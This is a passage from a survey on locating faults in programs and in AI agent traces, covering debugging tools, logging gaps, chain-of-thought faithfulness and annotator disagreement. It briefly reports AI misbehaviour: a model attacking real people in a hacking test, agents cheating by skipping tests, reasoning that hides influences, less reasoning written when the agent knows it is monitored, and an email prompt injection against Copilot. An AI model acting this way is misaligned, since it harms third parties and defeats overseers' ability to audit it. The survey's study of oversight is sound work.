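The participants also differed in what information they had besides the list. NanoXML printed an error message with a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed, so even students without Tarantula had a good starting point. The Tetris bug produced no error message. Parnin and Orso suggest that this might explain why the list helped with Tetris and not with NanoXML. The professionals in the 2016 experiment did not even have a description of the bug, so they had fewer other clues to use.

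Skill is a less convincing explanation. The strong students gained most in the 2011 experiment and the professionals gained a great deal in 2016, which suggests that using a hint takes some experience. But the Brazilian participants included people with only a basic knowledge of the programming language, and they still found more bugs with the tool. Since rank, program size, available clues and skill all varied between experiments, we can't tell how much each contributed.

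Programmers set a high standard for these tools. Kochhar, Xia and colleagues (2016), in *Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization*, surveyed 386 practitioners in more than 30 countries. About 74% said they would regard a tool as successful if the fault appeared among its first five entries, and they preferred a list of methods to a list of single lines. People do not always act as they predict in surveys, but these answers match the behavior of the professionals who mostly stopped reading after five entries.

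Researchers were slow to check their tools against such standards. *Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques* (Ang, Perez and colleagues, 2017) examined 104 papers that cited the 2011 experiment and found 19 that had tried to act on its recommendations. More of them now counted the entries a person would have to read instead of expressing the fault's rank as a percentage of the program. This was an improvement, because a percentage can make an unhelpful rank look good. A rank of 83 in NanoXML is less than 2% of the code, but it did not help the students. The review also found only five new experiments or surveys with users in six years. Most researchers who tried to make their tools' results easier to understand had not tested whether anyone understood them better.

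### Tools that answer questions or ask them

A ranked list puts unrelated lines of code next to each other and gives no reason for any of them. The students in Parnin and Orso's study asked for the values of variables, the names of the surrounding methods and an explanation of why each line was in the list. Some tools are designed to provide this context.

The Whyline, by Ko and Myers, lets a programmer click on a part of the program's output that looks wrong and choose a question about it, such as "why is this rectangle blue?" The tool uses slicing to find the statements that produced the colour, and the programmer can then ask about those statements. Ko and Myers tested it with 20 people on two real bugs in ArgoUML, a 150,000-line program for drawing software diagrams. Parnin and Orso report that people with the Whyline finished about twice as fast as people with an ordinary debugger.

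*Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) presents Enlighten, a tool in which the programmer answers questions about the program's values. Enlighten calculates Ochiai scores, picks a suspicious method call, and shows its inputs and outputs. The programmer marks values as correct or incorrect, and Enlighten recalculates the scores and picks another call. Each value marked correct counts as an extra passing test, with ten times the weight of an ordinary one.

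Li and colleagues illustrate this with a stack, a structure in which a program adds and removes items at the top. Removing an item from an empty stack should have no effect, but in the faulty version it reduces the item count from 0 to −1. The failing test adds an item, clears the stack, tries to remove another item and then crashes when it reads the top of the stack.

1. The method that clears the stack has the highest Ochiai score, because only the failing test calls it. Enlighten shows that the count was 0 after this call. The programmer marks that as correct, and the method's score falls from 1.00 to 0.71.
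2. Enlighten turns to the call that crashed. The count was already −1 when this call began, so the programmer marks the input as incorrect. This tells Enlighten to look at what happened earlier.
3. Enlighten shows the call that removes an item. The count was 0 before it and −1 after it, and the programmer can see the fault.

The initial ranking was wrong here, but that did little harm because the programmer could reject the top suspect by looking at one number. Judging whether a count should be 0 is also much easier than judging whether a line of code is correct in isolation.

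Li and colleagues tested Enlighten on bugs that a plain ranking handled badly. Each of 24 graduate students worked on one bug with Enlighten and one without. On two easier bugs, everyone succeeded, in an average of 9.4 minutes with Enlighten and 15.5 without. On two harder ones, all 12 attempts with Enlighten succeeded, in an average of 9.5 minutes, while 7 of 12 attempts without it succeeded, in an average of 23.2 minutes.

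One of the harder bugs was the NanoXML fault from the 2011 experiment, which allows a rough comparison with the ranked list. All six people who used Enlighten on it succeeded, in about 9 minutes on average. In 2011, the students who solved it with Tarantula's list averaged between 15 and 20 minutes, depending on the group. The comparison favors Enlighten somewhat, because Li and colleagues answered participants' general questions about what parts of the code were for. But participants without Enlighten could ask the same questions, and two of the six who tried the NanoXML bug that way failed.

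People make mistakes when they answer such questions. On average, Enlighten's users needed 67% more questions than a simulated user who always answered correctly, although 71% of them needed no more than the simulated user. In a separate simulation, Li and colleagues made a simulated user accept wrong values as correct 30% of the time. The tool then needed about 43% more questions but still found more than 99% of the faults. They did not simulate a user who rejects correct values.

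The results for both the Whyline and Enlighten are encouraging, but they come from small experiments run by the tools' own developers. Both teams compared their tool with ordinary debugging, not with a ranked list, so it is plausible but not well established that questions help programmers more than rankings do.

### Pointing a reviewer to a suspicious step

The Tarantula and Ochiai formulas are of limited use for agent traces. They need many tests that run the same numbered lines, whereas two runs of an agent at the same task may share almost no steps. Suspicious steps usually have to be found another way, such as by having a language model read the trace. Once a tool has chosen some steps, though, the reviewer is in much the same position as a programmer with a list of suspicious lines, so several lessons should carry over.

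A tool's designers should count the steps a reviewer has to read before reaching the decisive error, and aim for five or fewer. Percentages are even more misleading for traces than for programs. In a run of 10,000 steps, a tool that always placed the decisive error in the top 1% could still leave the reviewer with 100 steps to read, each perhaps several pages long. A tool that can't meet the five-step target may still help by pointing to the right part of the run, as the lists in the Brazilian experiment seem to have done with programs.

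The tool should also show the reviewer why a step is suspicious. Suppose it flags step 6 of the 40-step run, where the agent writes that the sales report covers orders before the end date. That sentence looks as harmless as `free(seat_device);`, and a reviewer who sees it alone will probably move on. If the tool shows it next to the specification's "up to and including the end date", the contradiction is obvious. A reviewer who can open the files as they stood at step 6, or run the report, can then confirm the diagnosis, much as the professionals did with their breakpoints.

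Questions may work better than flags where the reviewer has information that the tool lacks. The shop's accountant could answer "Should the report include orders from the last day?" without reading any of the trace. But this only works if someone knows the correct answer. Enlighten's users dealt with things like basic arithmetic, where the right value is clear. A reviewer of a research agent may not know what a given experiment should have produced.

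Flags may lead reviewers to skip reading the run. The students who looked over the code only briefly before turning to the suspicious lines tended to debug inefficiently, and a reviewer who jumps straight to a flagged step may likewise lack the background to judge it. Reading the task and skimming the run first is probably sensible, at least when the run is short enough, although the evidence comes from students working on very small programs.

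Every participant in these experiments knew that the program was faulty, whereas an auditor often doesn't know whether a run contains a failure. A tool that ranks the steps of a sound run will still put some step first, and the auditor may spend ten minutes looking for a fault in it. Several students abandoned Tarantula after a few false leads, even though they knew the program had a bug. Auditors who see mostly sound runs will have more reason to abandon such a tool, unless it can also report that it found nothing.

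## Does the record show what the agent did and why?

A reader can find only what the record contains, and in ordinary software the record often contains too little. In *Be Conservative*, Yuan, Park and colleagues (2012) examined a random sample of 250 reported failures from five large, widely used software systems. For more than half of the failures, the existing log messages were not good enough for a proper diagnosis.

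Most of the failures that had left no message followed a few common patterns. In one, a program requests a resource, such as a file, from the operating system, gets an error code back and continues without logging it. Yuan and colleagues built a tool, Errlog, that adds the missing log messages to a program's source code and slows the program by only 1.4%. In a controlled experiment, the extra messages cut diagnosis time by 60.7%. They were testing their own tool, so the gain elsewhere may be smaller.

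Like these logs, an agent's trace can lack information that a reviewer needs. It looks more complete because the harness can record every message and tool call without a programmer writing a log statement for each.

### Tool results that mislead

A tool result is only a message from the tool, and it can be wrong. Suppose that in the 40-step run the agent notices its mistake at step 33 and corrects the date comparison. The editing tool replies "file saved", but it found no matching line and changed nothing. The report still omits the last day, so a reviewer who trusts the trace will conclude that the comparison was not the fault. Unless the agent later printed the file, careful reading won't help. The reviewer needs the file itself, or a record of what each edit changed. (The experiment on AgentStepper, an interface for inspecting agent runs, includes a false success message among its tasks.)

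A tool can also act successfully on the wrong target. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 312 artificial runs in which an agent system must update a specific record, such as an order. In 216 of them, one component passes on a reference to a different but equally valid record. The later components work correctly, so the system updates the wrong record without an error. Only a final check, which compares the result with the task, reveals the mistake. Without that check, the trace would end with a successful update.

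Zhu and Pu gave five language models versions of these traces with different amounts of detail. With the full trace, the models named the step where the wrong reference entered in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. Some versions kept little more than each event's type and status and the links between events. One of these kept only fields with a direct equivalent in the OpenTelemetry conventions. With these reduced versions, the models still detected almost every failure, because the final check had marked it, but they named the step where the wrong reference entered in at most 0.5% of cases.

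The faulty runs come in pairs that differ only in where the wrong reference entered. Once Zhu and Pu hid the references, the two traces in each pair were identical, so any reader, however skilled, would have had to guess. When given indistinguishable pairs, two of the five models named a single origin every time, even when the prompt told them to check whether the evidence supported one. The percentages apply to one artificial type of fault and probably won't carry over to real runs, but reviewers of real traces also need to be able to say that the record is inconclusive.

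### Effects that nobody recorded

A command often makes changes that its output doesn't show. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which proposes what investigators of AI incidents should be able to see, mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that modified the system until the computer was unusable. The trace of a run like that would normally contain the commands and their output, but not the state of the computer before and after.

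Deletions are especially hard to assess afterwards because a successful delete command may print nothing. In the run where an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment, a reviewer would have needed an earlier step or a source outside the trace to learn what the directory held.

The logs of agents that use a web browser have a similar problem. They consist of snapshots of the pages the agent visited, and Ezell and colleagues point out that these snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

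### Missing text and missing context

Sometimes the harness cuts part of a tool's output before the agent sees it. A coding agent may then fail to fix a bug because it never received one of the error messages. To explain this failure, the reviewer needs both the full output and the shortened version. If the trace contains only the full output, the agent appears to have ignored the message, and if it contains only the shortened version, the reviewer can't tell that there was a message.

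Compaction causes the same difficulty over longer stretches. Suppose the harness in the 40-step run had summarised the early steps before step 31, and the summary repeated the agent's misreading. The agent would then have dismissed the failed test at step 32 without the original specification in its prompt. If the trace showed the specification at step 6 but not the later summary, that decision would look more careless than it was. Whole stretches of the record can also be missing. A reviewer may have the lead agent's trace but not its sub-agents', and METR's investigators found gaps in the data on their hacking incident.

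Some records leave out what the agents read. Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, includes only the agents' outputs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded that in at least 21% of these failures, a developer could not reliably tell from the outputs which agent and step were responsible. When they reran the original system for one case to recover the missing inputs, most of the ambiguity disappeared.

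They then collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs and asked an AI auditor to find the decisive step in each. It succeeded in 30% of cases with the full trace and in 19% without the inputs. When they also removed the description of the system, such as the agents' roles and tools, accuracy fell to 17%. Accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%.

The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better with the full trace. Still, 30% is low for an auditor with all the recorded inputs and outputs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a complete record does not establish why a run failed, because someone still has to show that a particular action changed its chance of success.

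### What the agent's reasoning leaves out

An agent's reasoning text, often called its chain of thought, is usually the most direct evidence of why it did something. But this text can omit things that influenced the model's answer.

Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, for instance a remark that a professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches its answer to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

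*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six types of hint. Individual models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced them. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did, so a reviewer can't assume that a larger model gives a fuller account.

The rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that favored agreeing with someone, agreement between classifiers (kappa) was as low as 0.06, barely better than chance. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but about 28.6% of their final answers. The first figure may be too high, because keywords can match a mention of a hint that doesn't acknowledge its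 influence, but the gap is a strong reason to keep the thinking text as well as the final message.

These experiments used single questions, whereas an agent works through many steps and reads far more material. They are still relevant to the 40-step run, where it is unclear whether the old report code led the agent to misread the specification. The old code could have influenced the agent even if the reasoning at step 6 doesn't mention it.

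A model can also give a reason that doesn't explain its behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the test, through software they relied on. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A reviewer who accepted the written reason would attribute the attack to a factual mistake, but correcting that mistake might not have prevented it.

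Agents may do some reasoning that they never write down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes recent AISI tests in which models solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. An agent with this ability could make a fairly complicated decision and leave only the result in its trace. According to the report, agents in OpenAI's own tests also wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

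### Remarks about being tested

Models often consider whether they are in a test. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in the pre-release testing behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), according to the same news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

Such a remark is useful to an auditor because it is a reason to doubt that the agent would behave the same way in ordinary use. Its absence is less informative. According to a forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as its text. In 43% of audit transcripts, this activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figure is not comparable with AISI's 96%, which covers any consideration of the question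 in a different set of tests. In the post, cheema also complains that Anthropic did not report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A reviewer who sees the remark therefore still does not know what the agent would otherwise have done.

### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

Reasoning text can be useful even when it is incomplete. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained its plan to cheat by skipping tests. A reviewer who saw only the actions would have had to notice the skipped tests and then work out whether the agent had skipped them by accident.

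For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for AISI and concluded that written reasoning is currently the most informative signal for monitoring AI systems. Records of actions alone provide a minimum level of oversight, and work best when the harm is obvious from the action itself. Many agent failures are harder to spot. The wrong date comparison in the sales report, for example, is an ordinary line of code, and only the reasoning at step 6 shows how it got there.

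Recent incidents support this view. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that when agents hacked other companies, they left a good deal of evidence in reasoning text, logs and other records, which made the behaviour much easier to notice. These are only the incidents that people found, so we can't tell from them how many others left no such evidence.

Reasoning text may not stay useful. AISI's later technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected.

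For now, a reviewer can reasonably treat the reasoning as a witness statement. If an agent writes that it will fake a result, that is strong evidence and gives the reviewer a place to look. If it writes that a test failed because of outdated sample data, the reviewer should check the data. If it doesn't mention a possible influence, the reviewer has learned little about whether that influence mattered.

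### What to keep for a later investigation

Public information about an incident often leaves several explanations open. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an email with hidden instructions could make the system reveal confidential data. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a genuine request, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To tell which, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and documentation of Copilot's defences.

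They recommend that companies keep this kind of information by default. The table applies their main categories to the 40-step run.

| What to keep | What it could settle in the 40-step run |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including system prompts and material from files or websites | Whether the agent still had the specification when it dismissed the failed test |
| The model's reasoning, replies and actions | How it understood "up to and including the end date" |
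| Inputs and outputs of the harness's own components | Whether the harness shortened the specification or the test results |
| Tool versions, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use | Whether an edit that reported success changed the file |
| Exact model and system version, with settings such as the random seed | Whether a repeat uses the same system that failed |
| Times and identifiers for each event | Which agent or component acted, and in what order |

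They also ask developers to log changes between versions, so that investigators can check whether a recent update introduced a problem.

The complete inputs are probably the most valuable addition to a record that has only outputs. In the experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, they helped the AI auditor far more than rerunning parts of the failed run, which raised its accuracy at identifying the decisive step only from 30% to 33%. Inputs can be recorded without changing the agent, since the researchers captured them with a small program between the agent and the model. A harness can save space by storing each message once and noting which messages went into each model call.

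Full records contain private information, which is a good reason not to keep or share everything indefinitely. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller ones on request. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detected violations of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing.

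A 30-day limit could easily be too short for the sales report. If the shop's accountant notices the missing days at the end of the year, the project's files will still contain the faulty comparison, but the trace that explains it may be gone. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when agents help with financial decisions or can make purchases from users' accounts.

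The agent should not be able to alter the record either. Rein recommends that developers protect the systems that record and display traces as security-critical infrastructure. At a minimum, the harness should write its log somewhere the agent's tools cannot reach.

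## Do experts agree on which step caused the failure?

People who read the same failed run usually agree that something went wrong but often name different steps as the cause. Locating an error exactly is hard even without having to decide whether it caused the failure. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators looked for the first false claim in language models' step-by-step reasoning about physics and mathematics problems. In an early trial with 18 pieces of reasoning, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% on the exact step of the first error. Agreement on the step rose to 64% when answers one step apart counted as matching.

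Agent runs are harder to judge, because the first mistake may be harmless. The reviewer has to find the mistake that decided the outcome.

### The decisive error

Most researchers use a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that introduced the Who&When collection of failed runs. Let τ be a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if it failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. To test whether a mistake at step t was decisive:

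1. Keep every step before t as it was.
2. Replace the action at step t with a correct one.
3. Adjust the later steps so that they follow correctly from the new action.

Call the altered run τₜ. The mistake is decisive if the original run failed and the altered one succeeds. A run can contain several decisive errors, so Zhang and colleagues take the earliest:

t* = min { t : step t is a mistake, Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0 }

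In the 40-step run, correcting the mistake at either step 6 or step 32 would have saved the report. Both mistakes are therefore decisive, and the one at step 6 came first.

This answer depends on a judgement about what counts as a mistake. If a careful agent took over at step 1 and did everything right, the run would succeed too. The only reason not to blame steps 1–5 is that reading the old report code first seems a reasonable way to begin. An expert who thinks the agent should have opened the specification first could blame step 1.

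The third part of the test is also vague. Taken literally, it makes almost any mistake decisive, because correcting the mistake also makes every later step go right. If the agent opened the wrong folder at step 3 and corrected itself at step 4, step 3 would be the decisive error, which is absurd. In practice, annotators seem to imagine a narrower change, in which later steps differ only where they depended on the mistake.

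Annotators have to imagine this version of the run because nobody has carried it out. That is fairly easy in the 40-step run, where one misread sentence explains the whole failure, but much harder when the correct action would have been a web search whose results nobody has seen. Zhang and colleagues note that their annotators had to visit the websites an agent had used and check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

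Chen and colleagues instead define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a component meant to catch mistakes misses one, they blame the missed check, because the run could still have succeeded until then. In the 40-step run, the test suite at step 31 was the check, and the agent dismissed its result at step 32. Two careful reviewers could therefore agree on what happened and still choose different steps, 6 and 32.

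### The labels in Who&When

Three experts on AI agents labelled the 184 failed runs in Who&When, in which teams of agents had tried to answer real-world questions. The experts first divided the runs among themselves, with one person labelling each run. All three then discussed the labels marked as uncertain until they agreed, and finally they checked each other's work.

The labelling took the three experts 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or just under half an hour per run. Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. Most of the runs were also short, with at most ten steps in 126 of them and 130 in the longest.

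The three experts discussed the final labels until they agreed, so the unanimous labels don't show how often they would have chosen the same step independently. Under the formal definition, the earliest decisive error counts, whoever made it and however minor it looked. But the experts' written instructions were to choose the responsible agent first, to "allow for some subjectivity", and to pick the agent with the most serious mistake if several had made one. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, the experts still had to choose an agent.

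Ma, Zhang and colleagues (*DoVer*, 2025) later re-examined 29 of the runs and considered the original label uncertain in 14. In 7 of those 14, they saw no clear error at the labelled step.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a different problem when they searched the text of all 184 traces. Fifty-eight came from Magentic-One, a team in which a lead agent directs several specialists. In 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the lead agent and ended the run. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. For 21 of these 25 failures, the experts who labeled Who&When blamed one of the specialists, usually the one that browses the web. Some of the blamed agents may well have made mistakes earlier, but the experts had to name an agent and could not record a harness failure.

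### When experts work independently

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement between annotators instead of resolving it. They used technical interviews and a test task to hire three people with between five and more than ten years of experience in AI. Each annotator read all 289 runs in a new collection, MP-Bench, and decided independently whether each step had helped cause the failure. The annotators also wrote their reasons and what the agent should have done instead.

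All three experts marked only 16% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two experts marked 28%, and only one marked the remaining 56%. Pairs of experts disagreed on up to roughly 60% of these steps.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. They leave out the steps that nobody marked, on which all three experts agreed. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, so one who marked every doubtful step would often have marked steps that the others didn't. Even so, a developer who hired just one of these experts would have received a noticeably different list of faults depending on which one they hired.

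A pilot in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of the guesswork about causes. Three computer science undergraduates looked for any error, decisive or not, in 50 failed runs totaling 1,373 steps. They had to cite evidence for each error, such as an instruction the agent had broken or a tool result it had contradicted. Comments like "the agent seems off-track" didn't count. For the errors on which all three agreed, they then judged whether the agent had later repaired the error, carried it through to the final outcome, or left it uncorrected but harmless.

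The table compares the pilot with later work. All the figures are kappa except the one for Chen and colleagues, which is Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure.

| Study | What people judged | What they had | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, pilot | Whether a step contained an error | The trace | 0.54 |
| Qi and colleagues, pilot | What became of the error | The trace | 0.38 |
| Chen and colleagues | The decisive step | The trace with complete inputs | 0.64 |
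| Qi and colleagues, coding runs | The decisive step | The trace, the failed tests and three AI drafts | 0.67 |
| Qi and colleagues, customer-service runs | The decisive step | The trace, the unmet requirements and three AI drafts | 0.91 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Several labels, including the decisive error | The trace and one AI draft | 0.78–0.94 |

The pilot's kappa was only moderate for finding errors (0.54) and lower for judging whether later steps relied on them (0.38), which required a student to follow each error through the rest of the run. Experienced reviewers might do better than these students.

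The higher figures in the lower rows come from people who had more help. AI drafts probably raise agreement partly by steering everyone towards the same answer. However, no single AI model determined the labels in the work by Qi and colleagues, since each model's suggestion matched the final label in 31% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and the type of run.

The 0.67 for coding runs also leaves out the hardest cases. Qi and colleagues started with 110 coding runs, which averaged about 120 steps, and dropped 24 in which no two of the three annotators had chosen the same step. In the remaining 86, pairs of annotators agreed 67% of the time, which implies that all three chose the same step in about 43 of the original 110 runs, even though they knew which tests had failed and had all seen the same AI drafts.

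Agreement was much higher on the customer-service runs, perhaps partly because the traces averaged only 29 steps. The tasks also came with written rules for the agent, so annotators could often point to the rule it had broken.

### Why they choose different steps

Experts sometimes disagree because they have different ideas of a good strategy. In one example, an analyst expects a team of agents to search the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code (In et al.). Only the first analyst will count starting with code as a mistake. Reading the trace can't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show how the other strategy would have turned out.

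A run can also contain several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. Ma and colleagues found this in 9 of their 14 uncertain cases. In one, the agents first looked for a web page by scrolling and later tried a calendar. During the calendar attempt, the lead agent told the browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Both agents were at fault, so labelling only one of them as responsible is arbitrary. Blame was shared in a similar way in 5 of the 14 cases.

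Failed runs also contain many mistakes that turn out not to matter. The 50 runs in the pilot had an average of 7.6 errors that all three students agreed on. Of those that were not decisive, the agents later repaired 62%, and another 7% were never repaired but had no effect.

Qi and colleagues describe a 49-step run in which a customer asks an airline's agent to change a booking and to look into upgrading to business class within a $200 budget.

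| Step | What the agent does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Searches for flights without applying the customer's preferred hours | The next step still produces a suitable flight |
| 13 | Leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations | Later cost estimates are wrong |
| 25 | Offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline requires one cabin class for the whole booking | The system charges for two business-class seats and the payment fails |
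| 33–43 | Keeps trying other ways to pay | The agent gives up and passes the customer to a human |

The annotators chose step 25, where the agent made the impossible offer. The agent could still have made that offer if it had included the insurance fee. Without the offer, it would have had no reason to keep retrying the payment. The choice is sensible, but it required understanding the airline's rules and how the errors were connected. A reviewer who started from the end of the run might well have stopped at the payment errors.

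Sometimes correcting one step would not prevent the failure. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of 95 runs. Suppose the agent in the 40-step run also converts a currency wrongly at step 20. Correcting only step 6 would still leave the report wrong. Whether step 6 is decisive then depends on whether the reviewer assumes step 20 is corrected too, and the definition is unclear on this.

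### From the mistake to the visible failure

A long gap between a mistake and its visible effects gives reviewers more steps to choose from. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed coding runs and found that trouble typically became visible well after the decisive error. They also marked the point after which the agent never recovered. It fell between the two, at a median of about step 12.

In 39% of the runs, the agent could no longer recover once it made the decisive error. In 239 runs, it could still have recovered for more than ten steps after the error. Zhao and colleagues blame the original mistake in all of these runs, but a reviewer using Chen and colleagues' definition might blame a missed chance to correct it.

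Wang and colleagues measured the gap differently, by having an AI model read each of their 95 failed runs and find the origin of the failure, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the outcome. The median origin was 18% of the way through the run. The median distance from the origin to the final wrong output, or to the end of the run if there was no output, was 67% of the run's length. The median distance in the Who&When runs was only 5.5 steps because most of those runs are short, but the longest distance was 126.

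The model's answer matched the human label in 40 of 88 Who&When runs. In 37 runs its answer was an earlier step, usually because an agent's plan already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step merely acted on it. In the other 11 its answer was a later step, usually because the agents had repaired the mistake made at the labelled step and a different fault caused the failure. No people labelled the same runs with this method, so these results don't prove the human labels wrong. But they suggest that much of the disagreement is about how far back to trace the cause of a failure.

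Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where reviewers could blame different steps for the failure. The agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The failure began with the renaming, but a reviewer could also blame the misdirected message, since the agent could still have written to the right person after changing its own name. Or they could blame the waiting, since the agent could have checked on any of those turns who had received the question.

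### Poor reading or no single answer?

These results could mean that people are bad at finding the cause of a failure, or that many failures have no single cause. Each explanation is partly right, but for a different part of the task.

The students' pilot is the best evidence that people miss things. Whether a step contradicts an earlier tool result shouldn't depend on the reader's preferred strategy, yet agreement on such errors was only moderate. Ma and colleagues saw no clear error in some labelled steps, which may be another sign that people miss things but could also reflect different interpretations.

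Ma and colleagues tested corrections by editing an agent's instructions or plan at a suspected step and rerunning the system from there. They found that any one of several corrections could repair the same run. In such a run, reviewers who know of the same mistakes can choose different ones as the decisive error and all be right. This is probably common in long runs with several attempts, so better training alone would not bring reviewers into full agreement.

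The professionals who debugged `find` and `grep` agreed much more, but they could run the programs repeatedly. The researchers also compared the professionals' explanations instead of requiring everyone to name the same line.

How to score reviewers depends on why they disagree. If some of them missed something, researchers can have several people read each run and discuss it, then count anyone who disagrees with the resulting label as wrong. But if a run has several good answers, this method penalises good reviewers. A reviewer who chose step 32 in the 40-step run would get no credit, even though a correction at that step would have saved the report.

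A model's score can depend heavily on the quality of the labels. When Ma and colleagues tested GPT-5 on their 29 runs, it matched the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. The samples are small, but an average over all 29 runs would be a poor measure of how well the model reads traces.

A perfect score is also the wrong standard when people disagree this much. Two annotators chose the same step in about 52% of the 110 coding runs that Qi and colleagues started with, so a reviewer who matched one of them in half of the runs would be doing about as well as another annotator.

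One approach, which In and colleagues propose, is to give partial credit. They rank the steps in each run by how many experts marked them, and a reviewer scores better by putting the most widely marked steps near the top. This accepts more than one answer, but a step where only one expert notices a subtle fault ranks below a step that three experts mark because they share an obvious but mistaken reading.

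Researchers can avoid relying on human labels by planting the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Researchers inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, so the decisive step is known. But planted errors can be too easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested a simple classifier that read each step's reasoning on its own. It found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs from the two agent systems that recorded their reasoning. A high score on those runs may show only that a reviewer noticed odd wording.

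Rerunning a corrected version is closer to what the definition requires. If the run now succeeds, that supports the reviewer's choice, even if it differs from the labeled step. But one success is weak evidence, as with any rerun of an agent. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) mentions a method, ReplayRCA, that addresses this by also restoring the run to the same point and repeating the original action as a placebo. If the corrected version succeeds much more often than the placebo, the step probably mattered.

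These tests are often inconclusive. Ma and colleagues could confirm or refute only 30% to 60% of the suspected causes they tested, depending on how hard the tasks were. The rerun shows little about whether the reviewer chose the right step if the agent fails to carry out the correction, for example because it can't use the web page it needs.

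## How long does careful review take, and does attention last?

Experts disagree about traces partly because they miss things, and how much they miss depends on how long they read and how well they concentrate. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports that carefully labeling 148 agent traces took about two hours per trace.

Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging went through each trace in order. They recorded the location, type, evidence and severity of every error, and scored the whole run on points such as security and planning. This took an average of 30 minutes per trace for GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, and 40 minutes per trace for SWE-bench, a set of software repairs. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds of about 20 minutes each, bringing the total to about 110 minutes per GAIA trace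 and 120 minutes per SWE-bench trace.

The reviewers did not check anything outside the trace, such as whether a web page supported what the agent wrote about it. Deshpande and colleagues note that doing so would have taken even longer.

The annotators also had an easier job than many auditors. They found errors in 144 of the 148 traces, so they rarely had to read a whole trace and conclude that it had no errors.

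### Why checking a label is weaker than labelling again

The researchers reviewed 63 of the traces and changed the labels on 5.3% of GAIA spans and 5.6% of SWE-bench spans. (A span is one recorded operation, roughly a step.) Deshpande and colleagues take these low rates as a sign of high agreement between annotators.

Agreement between annotators probably overstates how reliable the labels are when the second annotator only checks the first one's work. If a label looks reasonable, it is easiest to leave it alone. Errors the first annotator missed are even harder to catch, because there is no label to question. When two people label a trace independently, each has to find the errors unaided, so a match between them is much better evidence that an error is really there.

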